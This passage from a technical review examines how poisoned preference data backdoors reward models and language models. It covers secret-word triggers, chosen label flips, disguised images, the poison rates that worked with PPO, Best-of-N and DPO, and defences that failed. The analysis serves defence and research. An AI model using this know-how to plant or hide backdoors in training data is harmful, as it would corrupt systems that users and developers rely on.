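Weights that can be identified in principle may still take too long to compute. Agarwal and colleagues' efficient algorithm looks for cycles of comparisons that contradict one another. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, but A only ties C, at least one of the three results must be corrupted. A linear program gives every pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1. The values in each short inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the total for each item is capped. The algorithm then deletes the most suspicious pairs and runs a variant of Rank Centrality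 on the rest.

The proof allows the attacker to corrupt at most this fraction of each item's pairs:

log(average degree) / (125 × log n)

Even if voters compare all pairs, the tolerated fraction is at most 0.8%, far below the quarter at which identification becomes impossible. With 1,000 items and an average degree of 100, it is about 0.5%, or less than one pair per item, so the guarantee permits no corruption.

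As with Byzantine Spectral Ranking, the algorithm performed far better than its guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues tested it at corruption rates of 5% to 25% on synthetic data with 50 items and about eight comparisons per item. Its error stayed flat until the corruption rate became large, while the error of ordinary methods rose steadily. In the version with sampling noise, each pair's result came from about 1,560 simulated votes.

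### Adversaries who vote independently

Suh and colleagues study a much weaker adversary. A share η of the votes follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the remaining votes follow the same model with the probabilities reversed. The malicious voters can't coordinate, respond to the honest votes or concentrate on one pair.

Their votes are so predictable that an analyst can correct for them. If honest voters choose A over B 75% of the time and 40% of voters are adversarial, A's overall share is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%. An analyst who knows η can recover the honest share as

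(observed share − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1)

which here is (0.55 − 0.40)/0.20 = 0.75. A known adversarial majority would be no harder to handle, because the analyst could flip every vote first. The one-half limit of Datar and colleagues therefore depends on malicious voters being free to imitate an honest population with different preferences.

The correction also magnifies sampling noise. The number of votes needed to identify the K best items, where K is now the length of the list, grows in proportion to 1/(2η − 1)². This factor is about 1.6 when 90% of votes are honest, 25 when 60% are honest and 2,500 when 51% are honest. Suh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

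If η is unknown, their method has to estimate it first, and the factor in the guarantee becomes 1/(2η − 1)⁴. With 60% honest votes, the factor is 625 instead of 25. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this increase.

Other work on unreliable raters excludes malicious ones. In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) do not use the Bradley–Terry model and allow raters to differ greatly, but they assume that every rater leans towards the correct order on every pair.

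### Cleaning preference data for language models

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies this kind of theory to language-model preference data. It treats the responses to a single prompt as the items and puts the log-odds of every comparison into a table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the entry for responses i and j is the difference between their scores. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. Robust principal component analysis, which separates a low-rank table from a small number of large errors, can then identify the corrupted entries.

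The abstract of *CURATRON* advertises recovery with a number of corrupted comparisons per response that grows in proportion to n. The constant of proportionality is very small. The paper limits the largest number of corrupted entries in any row or column, so the cap applies to each response separately, as in the work of Agarwal and colleagues. For the Bradley–Terry model, the cap is

n / (1024 × μ²)

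where μ measures how unevenly the table's structure is spread over the responses. Its smallest possible value is 1, so the theorem permits the attacker to corrupt at most about 0.1% of each response's comparisons. A single prompt would need at least 1,024 responses before the guarantee allowed even one corrupted comparison per response. It would also need more than a billion votes on each pair.

The smallest value, μ = 1, occurs only when half the responses share one score and the other half share another. If the most extreme score is three standard deviations from the average, μ² is 5 and the cap falls to 0.02%. The paper's formula for μ gives an even lower cap because it contains a factor of √(n/2). Taken literally, the formula would limit the attacker to less than 1/500 of a comparison, however many responses there were. The factor appears to be a mistake, since it doesn't follow from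 the paper's definition of μ.

In experiments, the method again worked at corruption rates far above those the guarantee covers. Nguyen and colleagues used 15 responses to one prompt and corrupted randomly chosen comparisons. With no missing data, their method reconstructed the table without error when 10% of comparisons were corrupted. Adding artificial bad responses as reference points raised the tolerated rate to 40%. Random corruption is easier to remove than an attack that concentrates on one response or keeps the false results consistent with one another.

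They also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with DPO on data for 80 prompts. The attack added five short, dismissive answers to each prompt and manipulated the comparisons to rank those answers higher. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model trained on the original data won 8.2% of the time. Training on the corrupted data reduced this to 0%, while cleaning that data before training raised it to 10.8%. Undoing the attack can't be the only reason for this result, because the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher than the one trained on the original data.

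This test favoured the method because the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert GPT-4's ratings of each response into comparisons, so the honest data matched the method's assumptions exactly. Human labels would include disagreement and circular preferences, which could look like corruption.

### What the guarantees have in common

All of these theorems concern a fixed list of items. Voters compare each item with many others, and there are enough honest comparisons of the same pair to estimate its true win rate. Much reward-model data has only two responses and one label per prompt, so there is no cycle of comparisons that could reveal a contradiction and no second vote to outweigh a false one. In the terms of Agarwal and colleagues, the two responses form a graph with a single link, so one flipped label corrupts every pair across the only cut.

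A reward model's shared parameters do connect different prompts, but none of these theorems covers that kind of connection.

Most of the guarantees also measure error over all the items together, which can hide a large change to one of them. If 1,000 items have equal weights and an attacker doubles the weight of one, that item goes from a tie to first place, but the relative error used by Datar and colleagues is only about 3%. *CURATRON* measures the share of item pairs in the wrong order, and moving one of 1,000 responses from last place to first reverses only 0.2% of the pairs. Suh and colleagues use a stricter standard that counts a single wrong item in the top K as failure, but their adversaries cannot choose which item to promote.

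## Experiments on poisoned reward models

A reward model generalizes across prompts, so a false label for one prompt can do damage on many others. Attackers can exploit this with a trigger, which makes the model apply a false preference to every prompt that contains it. They can also attack without a trigger by choosing which labels to flip. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with 0.3% to 10% of the labels poisoned.

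### A trigger that reverses judgement

Rando and Tramèr started from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's open language model. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, then trained it as a reward model on the harmlessness comparisons. To imitate a malicious annotator, they took random conversations from those comparisons, added a secret word to the end of each prompt and flipped the label.

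The table shows how often the finished reward models agreed with the annotators' original choices. Poison rates are shares of the harmlessness labels.

| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
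| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning had no consistent effect on prompts without the trigger, even at 10%, where the attack flipped 4,253 labels.

With the trigger, an accuracy of 42.5% may look like guesswork, but the model is doing something more systematic. The unpoisoned 7B model agrees with the annotators on 73.3% of triggered pairs. If the trigger reversed every one of its judgements, it would agree on the remaining 26.7%. A poison rate of 0.5% covers about two thirds of that distance:

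(73.3 − 42.5) / (73.3 − 26.7) = 66%

The smallest attack reverses the model's judgement on roughly two pairs in three. Poisoning 5% of the data reverses it on about 97% of pairs, which leaves little to gain from further poisoning. For the 13B model, the figures are 59% and 90%. These estimates assume that reversals are equally common among correct and incorrect judgements.

Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair's margin with the trigger against its margin without it. In the unpoisoned models, the two margins rise together. As the poison rate grows, the relationship turns negative, and the trigger increasingly reverses the ranking of pairs that had large margins without it.

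Accuracy changes unevenly from row to row. The 7B model's accuracy barely changes between 0.5% and 1%, but drops by almost eight points between 3% and 4%. With about 2,200 test pairs, sampling error is only about one point, so much of this unevenness probably comes from differences between training runs. The tables give one figure per setting, without repeated runs to show how large those differences are.

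Rando and Tramèr also tested whether an attacker would do better by choosing which conversations to poison. One attack chose those with the widest gap between the harmless and harmful responses, according to a clean reward model, and another chose only conversations about a single topic, such as murder. Lower triggered accuracy means a stronger attack. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, both attacks did worse than random selection, with triggered accuracies of 49.1% and 54.4%. At 3% they did better, with 29.0% and 30.2% compared with 38.2% for random selection, and by 5% all three were within about a percentage point. Rando and Tramèr conclude that selection makes little difference to the reward model.

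Every model was evaluated on the same test set, which showed that the single-topic attack also worked on other topics. The reward model had evidently connected the trigger with harmful answers in general. Every triggered prompt in its training data had a flipped label, so nothing in that data limited the connection to murder. Six other triggers, including one that was a single token (a short chunk of text), gave similar results.

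Passing the backdoor on to a language model was harder and took a poison rate of about 5% with PPO.

### Moving one response from last place to first

Wu and colleagues used no trigger. Their attacker picks a target outcome, which in the language-model experiment is a response to a prompt, and flips preference labels to promote or demote it. They promoted the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. The success rate of a promotion attack is the probability that the target outscores another outcome drawn at random. It therefore starts near zero, and a rate of 50% means that the lowest-scoring outcome now ranks in the middle.

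The language-model experiment used LLaMA-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, each labeled to show which of two answers is less harmful. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time in both directions. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed.

That result means only that one response moved from the bottom of the list to the top, not that the reward model came to prefer harmful responses in general. Wu and colleagues also ran this experiment only once, because of the computation it required, whereas they repeated their other experiments five times.

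The dataset also made the attack easier. Wu and colleagues explain that it has relatively few distinct prompts and responses, so many comparisons involve identical answers. The attacker can flip the labels on a large group of responses that match or resemble the target. This is close to Agarwal and colleagues' attack on a single item, where falsifying about 0.1% of all pairs was enough because every falsified pair involved that item. Comparing the experiment with their theorem would require knowing what share of the target's own comparisons the attacker flipped, which could be far higher than 0.3%.

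Attacks on other tasks needed more poisoned data. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on simulated robots, on Atari games with images as input, and on Amazon product reviews. The table shows how well their best promotion attacks worked.

| Task | Reward model | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful answers | LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | Neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
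| Product reviews | Neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews | Linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopping robot | Neural network | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopping robot | Neural network | 10% | About 90% |
| Robot arm and walking robot | Neural network | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | Neural network | 5% | Nearly 50% |

Demotion was often easier on the robot tasks. For the hopping robot, flipping 1% of labels was nearly always enough to push the best outcome below competing outcomes.

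These success rates compare the target with outcomes from the dataset, but a real attacker cares about future rivals. Wu and colleagues prove that success carries over to new rivals if the attacker optimises against a large enough sample of outcomes. For a class of reward functions with 20 dimensions, their formula requires about 1.3 million outcomes to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that the possible reward functions form a vector space, which suits a linear model better than a neural network.

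### Linear models and neural networks

The product-review experiment is the only one in which Wu and colleagues trained a linear model and a neural network on the same task. The linear model withstood about twice as much poison, although the two were almost equally accurate on honest test data, at 91.5% and 92.3%. The linear model fitted 92.3% of the training labels, while the network fitted all of them. A network with enough memorization capacity to fit every honest label, including the mistaken ones, can probably fit an attacker's labels too.

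A little algebra shows why flips have a more limited effect on a linear model. Its score is a weighted sum of a response's features. If a pair's margin is m, the correct label pushes the weights in one direction with strength 1 − σ(m), while the flipped label pushes them in the opposite direction with strength σ(m). Flipping the label therefore changes the total push by

σ(m) + (1 − σ(m)) = 1

times the difference between the two responses' features. The change is the same whatever the model has already learned. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives this property for a simplified form of DPO, and it holds for linear reward models for the same reason. In a neural network the features themselves change during training, so a flip has no such fixed effect.

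The attacker is also limited to reward functions the model can represent. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) includes this limit in its analysis of reward models that add a linear layer to a language model's internal features. If training adjusts only the linear layer, the attacker can aim only for weighted sums of the existing features. Training the features as well gives the attacker a wider range of reward functions to aim for.

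However, one comparison on one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. The best attacks on the linear model and the network were also of different kinds, which may explain some of the difference in results.

### Defences against flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences developed for classifiers and similar models. Two of them, spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift, are designed to find and remove anomalous examples. A third trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels so that no single label matters much, then corrects statistically for the noise.

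None of the defences tested on the language model made a significant difference when the attacker flipped 0.3% of labels. Wu and colleagues left out Meta-Sift because it needed too much computation at that scale. The defences may have failed because the data contains copies. If the attacker flips the labels on a whole group of similar responses, the false labels agree with one another and don't stand out.

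ALIBI did best elsewhere. With 10% of the product-review labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. It also helped on two of the three robot tasks. Discarding high-loss examples usually did little, even though the test gave this defence an unrealistic advantage by removing 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, a number a real developer wouldn't know.

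Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the labeling among more annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison. They point out that only 70 annotators labeled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the full PKU dataset, so four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of it.

Majority votes would help, but perhaps less than expected. Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious, three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, and the honest ones always agree. Malicious annotators would then form a majority on about 0.7% of pairs, more than double the 0.3% in the language-model attack. The votes would help more by preventing malicious annotators from choosing which pairs to control.

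### Chosen flips and random flips

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly that the choice of which labels to flip matters, because it compared chosen flips with random ones at the same poison rates. Its main aim was to interpret reward models, using a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can recognise. It used the safety-related features to find the comparisons that most strongly taught a reward model to prefer safe answers, then flipped those labels without adding a trigger.

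The experiments used reward models trained from the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 comparisons. The table shows the models' scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| Labels flipped | 1B, random | 1B, chosen | 3B, random | 3B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
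| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Flipping labels at random made almost no difference to safety. Flipping a chosen 0.5% of the labels, about 510, more than doubled the share of safety comparisons the models got wrong, from 7.7% to 16.9% for the smaller model and from 5.1% to 13.1% for the larger. Scores on ordinary chat stayed close to those of the clean models at every poison rate, so a general quality test would not have detected the attack.

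The experiment confirms that flipping 0.5% of labels can cause measurable harm without a trigger, but much less than in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. There, 0.5% with a trigger pushed accuracy below 50%. Without a trigger, the models preferred the safer answer in more than 70% of comparisons even when 5% of labels were flipped.

The choice of which conversations to poison also mattered more in the experiment without a trigger, and the missing trigger is a plausible reason. When all the poisoned prompts share a word that appears in no honest prompt, no honest labels on prompts with that word offset the false ones, so it hardly matters which conversations the attacker picks. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts counteract each false label, and random flips are too thinly spread to outweigh them anywhere.

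In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wenbin Wu measured how much random label flipping it takes to seriously damage a reward model. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on Anthropic's preference data with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. The average margin between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% flipped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

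Accuracy falls so little because random flips act like the independent adversaries that Suh and colleagues studied. Flipping a random share ε of labels multiplies a majority's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so the majority keeps some lead until half the labels are flipped. In the earlier example of a 75% majority for A, flipping 30% of labels lowers A's share to 60% and the margin from 1.10 to 0.41.

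By the same calculation, a model that matched the label frequencies exactly would lose at least half its margin once 25% of labels were false. DeBERTa's result fits this but Gemma's does not, so something about Gemma's training or the curve fitted to its results must have raised the estimate. Wu suggests that the larger model's capacity made it more robust. That's possible, but the two models also have different architectures.

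These rates are much higher than those in the attack studies, but Wenbin Wu was studying unreliable human judgement, where errors have no common purpose. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost eliminated the reward signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. People are most likely to make mistakes on these close calls, so honest errors may do more harm than random flips.

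In another test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained with 50% of preference labels flipped at random made picks that were no better than random ones, according to the clean model. The scores it gave them still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer without a clean model for comparison would see this as success.

Wu also asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, he secretly showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. So malware that flips an annotator's labels, one of the routes Wu and colleagues had proposed, might escape notice even if the annotator sees the altered choice.

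### Poison with honest labels

An attacker can poison preference data without falsifying any labels. In *BADREWARD*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models for image generators by supplying misleading pictures. Each picture looks ordinary to people, but the reward model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numerical features, gives it features similar to those of another image. Annotators can then label image pairs honestly, and the reward model still learns what the attacker wants.

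In one test, Duan and colleagues tried to make the image generator SD Turbo add eyeglasses when a prompt contained the word "old". They added poisoned pairs amounting to 3% of a dataset of 13,000, trained a reward model and used it to fine-tune the generator. Without poisoning, 11% of the generator's images for these prompts had eyeglasses. With the disguised images, the share rose to between 73% and 83%, depending on which image model the attacker had used. The paper's highest figure, 100%, appears to come from a version without the disguise, in which the attacker also controls the preferences.

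The disguised attack flips no labels, so a theorem that assumes a limit on the number of false votes offers no protection against it. The attack's 3% is a share of added image pairs and its success rate is a share of generated images, so neither figure is comparable with the 0.5% of flipped labels that changed Rando and Tramèr's reward model.

The stated poisoning rates are uncertain. Duan and colleagues describe using four, six and eight images per prompt for rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. If the number of prompts stayed the same, the smallest attack was half the size of the largest, not a third as it would be at the stated rates.

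### Limits of simulated attacks

None of these studies involved a real malicious annotator. The researchers who flipped labels edited finished public datasets, which gave their simulated attackers some unrealistic freedom. Wu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues let the attacker choose comparisons from the whole dataset, while a real annotator can falsify only the ones they receive. In the robot and Atari experiments, Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only part of the data, and the attackers' success declined fairly slowly as they knew less. They did not report this test for the language model.

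Editing an existing dataset can also weaken an attacker. Rando and Tramèr had to use prompts and responses that Anthropic had already collected, so their attacker could not write prompts to exploit the target model. But they also gave the attacker an advantage by assuming that nobody checks the labels for manipulation.

The largest reward model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but say that larger models are needed to confirm this.

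The experiments also don't establish the lowest poison rate that works. Rando and Tramèr found a clear effect at 0.5%, as did Shi and colleagues, but neither team tested any rate between zero and 0.5%.

The studies also don't show whether the attacker needs a certain share of the labels or a certain number, because each varied the poison rate within a dataset of fixed size. In a dataset ten times the size of Rando and Tramèr's, the attacker would need 2,120 false labels if the share is what matters, but still only 212 if the number is.

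## Experiments on language models trained from poisoned preferences

Poisoned labels harm users only if they change the language model's answers, because users don't see the reward model's scores. Researchers have changed these answers by poisoning between 0.5% and 5% of the preference data. The share an attack needs within that range depends on how the developer trains the language model, how freely the attacker can choose the poisoned pairs, and how big a change counts as success.

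### From a poisoned reward model to a backdoored language model

Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7B reward models to train language models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters with PPO. They tested each language model on 224 prompts, with and without the secret word, and used a clean reward model to score the answers for harmlessness. They removed the secret word before scoring, so any difference in score came from the answers.

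With no poison in the training data, adding the secret word to a prompt had no effect. The backdoor appeared when the attack poisoned 5% of the harmlessness labels and became stronger at 10%. It worked on prompts and topics absent from training. The two model sizes became vulnerable at about the same rate. For prompts without the secret word, the average harmlessness score of the answers stayed the same.

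Attacking the language model therefore required about ten times as much poison as attacking the reward model, or about 2,130 false labels instead of 212. A weak backdoor in the reward model can't fully explain the difference. Raising the poison from 4% to 5% lowered the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs only from 30.4% to 28.2%, but the attack on the language model failed at 4% and succeeded at 5%.

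Two changes to the experiment produced a backdoor with 3% poisoned data. One was running PPO for two epochs, or passes through the prompts, instead of one. This backdoor was weaker than the one from a single epoch with 5% poisoned data, even though the model was trained on more triggered prompts in total (about 2,550 compared with 2,130). Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts used in training.

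The other change was to poison only conversations about murder. The language model then gave harmful answers to triggered prompts about murder but seldom to those on other topics. The reward model's backdoor, by contrast, had spread from murder to harmful requests in general. A likely reason is that all the triggered prompts in the language model's training set were about murder, so it was never rewarded for a harmful answer about anything else.

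Reinforcement learning with PPO made the backdoor harder to plant, but once enough of the data was poisoned, it also made the backdoor work on unseen topics. Rando and Tramèr trained other 7B models only to imitate the preferred answers in the poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and these models did not acquire a backdoor that generalised in this way.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is "surprisingly robust" to their attack and that an attacker may find it impractical to poison 5% of the data. They suggest that RLHF tolerates poison because it already has to tolerate annotators who often disagree. That can't be the main reason, because the reward model is the part that learns from the noisy labels, and poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to compromise it.

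Their conclusion also depends on the experiment's assumptions. If PPO used fresh prompts, the language model would not be trained to respond to the secret word, and label checks might remove some of the poisoned data. But an attacker who could write prompts suited to the model being trained might need less than 5%.

The stable scores on ordinary prompts may hide a loss of usefulness. Rando and Tramèr say that their RLHF training was brittle and sometimes produced useless text. In their published samples, the models trained with 10% poison appear to answer several untriggered prompts with only three dots. A harmlessness score would not detect this problem, because such an answer is harmless.

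### Why the second stage can weaken the poison

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the language model writes. If the model never gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, the poisoned reward model has no harmful answer to reward. Finding high-reward answers is called exploration, and it is difficult when those answers are rare.

Suppose a model initially gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in a thousand, and writes one answer per prompt. With 212 triggered prompts, it would average 0.2 harmful answers per pass, so most passes would contain none. With 2,130 prompts, it would average about two. Rando and Tramèr point out that adding poison helps the attacker both by making the reward model more confident and by giving the language model more triggered prompts to explore.

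The KL penalty is a second obstacle. Rearranging the DPO formula from the start of this report gives the language model that best balances reward against the penalty:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. If a harmful answer's reward is Δ higher than a harmless answer's, training can multiply the odds of the harmful answer over the harmless one by exp(Δ/β). Raising those odds from 1:1000 to 1:1 requires a gap of about 6.9β, which is 0.69 when β is 0.1 and 3.5 when β is 0.5.

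This helps explain why a reward model can fail an accuracy test long before the language model produces harmful answers. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so a reward model that scores the harmful answer slightly higher counts as wrong, even though such a small margin barely changes the odds in the formula. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model's margins on triggered pairs moved further in the attacker's favour as the poison rate rose.

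Reinforcement learning does not always remove small amounts of poison. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They report that poisoning less than 2% of the training set planted a backdoor in models of various sizes, and that activating it lowered safety performance by an average of 73%.

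This attack gives harmful answers large positive rewards and refusals negative ones. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt a learned reward model first, and the 2% is a share of training data in general, not of preference labels. The result is therefore compatible with the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. It suggests that the obstacle in their experiment was getting the reward for harmful answers high enough, since reinforcement learning will then amplify the harmful behaviour.

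### Making every answer longer

Exploration is much less of a problem when the attacker wants more of something the model already does. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model write longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by the token. Their attack, RankPoison, flips preference labels without changing the texts. It chooses pairs where flipping the label favours the longer answer, and avoids those where flipping would most damage safety.

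They trained LLaMA-7B on clean demonstrations and then ran the reward-model and PPO stages on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. In the main experiment, they flipped 5% of the dataset's harmlessness labels, or roughly 16,500. For comparison, they also flipped 5% at random, but only among pairs in which annotators had rejected the longer answer, so every flip still rewarded length.

| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
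|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the reward model prefers the longer answer | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | n/a | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison had a larger effect than the random flips and did less harm to safety. At a poison rate of 1%, neither method gave longer answers on even half the prompts, and RankPoison needed a rate of at least 3% to do so.

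The reward model changed much less than the language model. The clean reward model slightly preferred shorter answers, and the poisoned one showed almost no preference either way. This small shift was enough to make the language model's answers 36% longer. Testing the reward model for an obvious bias towards length would not have revealed the poisoning.

Other results from Wang and colleagues show that a reward model's test scores poorly predict how the language model trained with it will behave. They trained the poisoned reward model for one, two or three epochs. The version trained for one epoch preferred longer answers most often, but the language model trained with it wrote the shortest answers of the three. Running PPO for longer made the attack more effective, as Rando and Tramèr also found.

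The method worked about equally well on LLaMA-13B, where 73.7% of answers became longer, and on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where 69.1% did. It worked much less well on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, where 50.2% of answers became longer. Safety training on clean data had already worked poorly on that model, which still gave harmful answers to 41% of prompts. In another test, on LLaMA-7B, the researchers flipped 5% of labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. Their measure of how often exclamation marks appear in answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

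Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor meant to lengthen answers only to questions containing the word "How". With this trigger, 70.2% of answers were longer than the clean model's. The backdoor also affected questions without the trigger, for which 54.4% of answers were longer.

The one defence tested removes the 5% of examples with the highest training loss. It lowered the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Honest examples that are hard to learn also have high loss, and some of these probably matter for safety.

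### Inserting new pairs into public datasets

A stronger attacker can write new responses as well as label them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds pairs to a public preference dataset in the hope that developers will download it. The attack uses no trigger and is meant to make the language model mention a particular name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light. The experiments covered 24 combinations of six names, two sentiments and two datasets.

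The table shows how much data they added and how often the reward model scored an answer with the planted mention above the answer people originally preferred. The last two columns are averages over the names and sentiments.

| Dataset | Original pairs | Added pairs | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 349,000 | 3,500 (1%) | 64.7% | 89.8% |
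| Anthropic helpfulness data | 44,000 | 2,000 (4.6%) | 22.2% | 87.8% |

Accuracy on the original preferences stayed at about 72% in both cases, so this test would not have revealed the attack.

On the Stanford data, even the clean reward model preferred the planted answers most of the time. A language model had written those answers, while the originals were Reddit replies, so better writing may partly explain the preference. The attack therefore had to change the reward model's preferences less on that dataset, which may be one reason 1% was enough.

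Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the language model with Best-of-N instead of PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model learns to imitate it. They repeated this for three rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the planted mentions became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of answers.

By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Ten of the twelve attacks aimed at positive mentions produced them on at least 95% of test prompts. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and five of those attacks produced them on 3% of test prompts or fewer. The strongest attacks would be easy to notice, because a model that praises Coca Cola in answer to almost every question is obviously faulty.

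Best-of-N makes exploration easier. Every attack succeeded if the language model already made the planted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. If mentions are spread evenly over prompts, the chance of finding at least one among 32 answers is then

1 − (1 − 0.053)³² ≈ 82%

The reward model can pick out that one answer and turn a rare mention into a training example for most prompts.

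Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted answers into the demonstrations that the language model imitated before the first round. The reported poisoning rate of 1% covers only the reward model's data. The 2,000 planted answers made up 5.1% of the demonstrations, because the Stanford dataset has many preference pairs for each prompt but only one demonstration.

To see how much the poisoned reward model contributed, the researchers had a clean one choose among the poisoned language model's answers. At first, the clean model rarely chose answers with planted mentions, even when some were available. It chose them often only when most of the answers contained planted mentions. The researchers therefore recommend taking demonstrations and reward-model data from separate sources. They didn't retrain the language model on the clean model's choices, so the experiment gives only an indirect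 estimate of how well separating the sources would work.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains the language model directly on the texts in the preference pairs, so it needs no exploration. An attacker can therefore put the desired answer in those pairs instead of waiting for the model to generate it. By this reasoning, DPO should be easier to poison than PPO.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to compromise DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, and poisoned pairs by adding a trigger and flipping the labels. Some of their attacks chose pairs at random, while others used a model trained on the clean data to select the pairs likely to have the most influence.

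GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 7B after five epochs of DPO.

| Poison rate | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data did about as much harm with selected pairs as poisoning 4% did with random pairs, and 0.5% had no visible effect when the pairs were random. A second measure, based on a clean reward model, showed the same pattern.

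The comparison between DPO and PPO is therefore weaker than it looks. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO but took the figure from Rando and Tramèr, who had put the threshold at 5%, or 3% under altered conditions. That experiment used random poison and one epoch of PPO. With random poison, DPO needed roughly as much as PPO, 4% to 5%.

Choosing which pairs to poison may still matter more for DPO than for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that selecting the pairs with the largest reward gaps did not make the attack on PPO more efficient, and they suspect that PPO's two-stage learning protects it against well-chosen poisoned pairs. An experiment that gave both methods the same poisoned pairs and the same amount of training would test this.

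To select the pairs, the attacker also needs the whole dataset and a model trained on a clean copy of it. The selection doesn't transfer well to other models. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, while Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

The trigger helped the attacker even more than selecting which preferences to flip. Without a trigger, flipping a selected 25% of the data was only about as effective as flipping a random 50%. The researchers consider such rates impractical.

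Vulnerability also increased with the number of epochs and, as the formula for the KL penalty predicts, with a lower β.

Anomaly detection failed when it removed the tenth of the data with the highest loss, as it had in the experiments on reward models. Removing the tenth with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the random poison. A trigger is easy to learn, which may be why some poisoned pairs have an unusually low loss.

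### Learning a preference without acting on it

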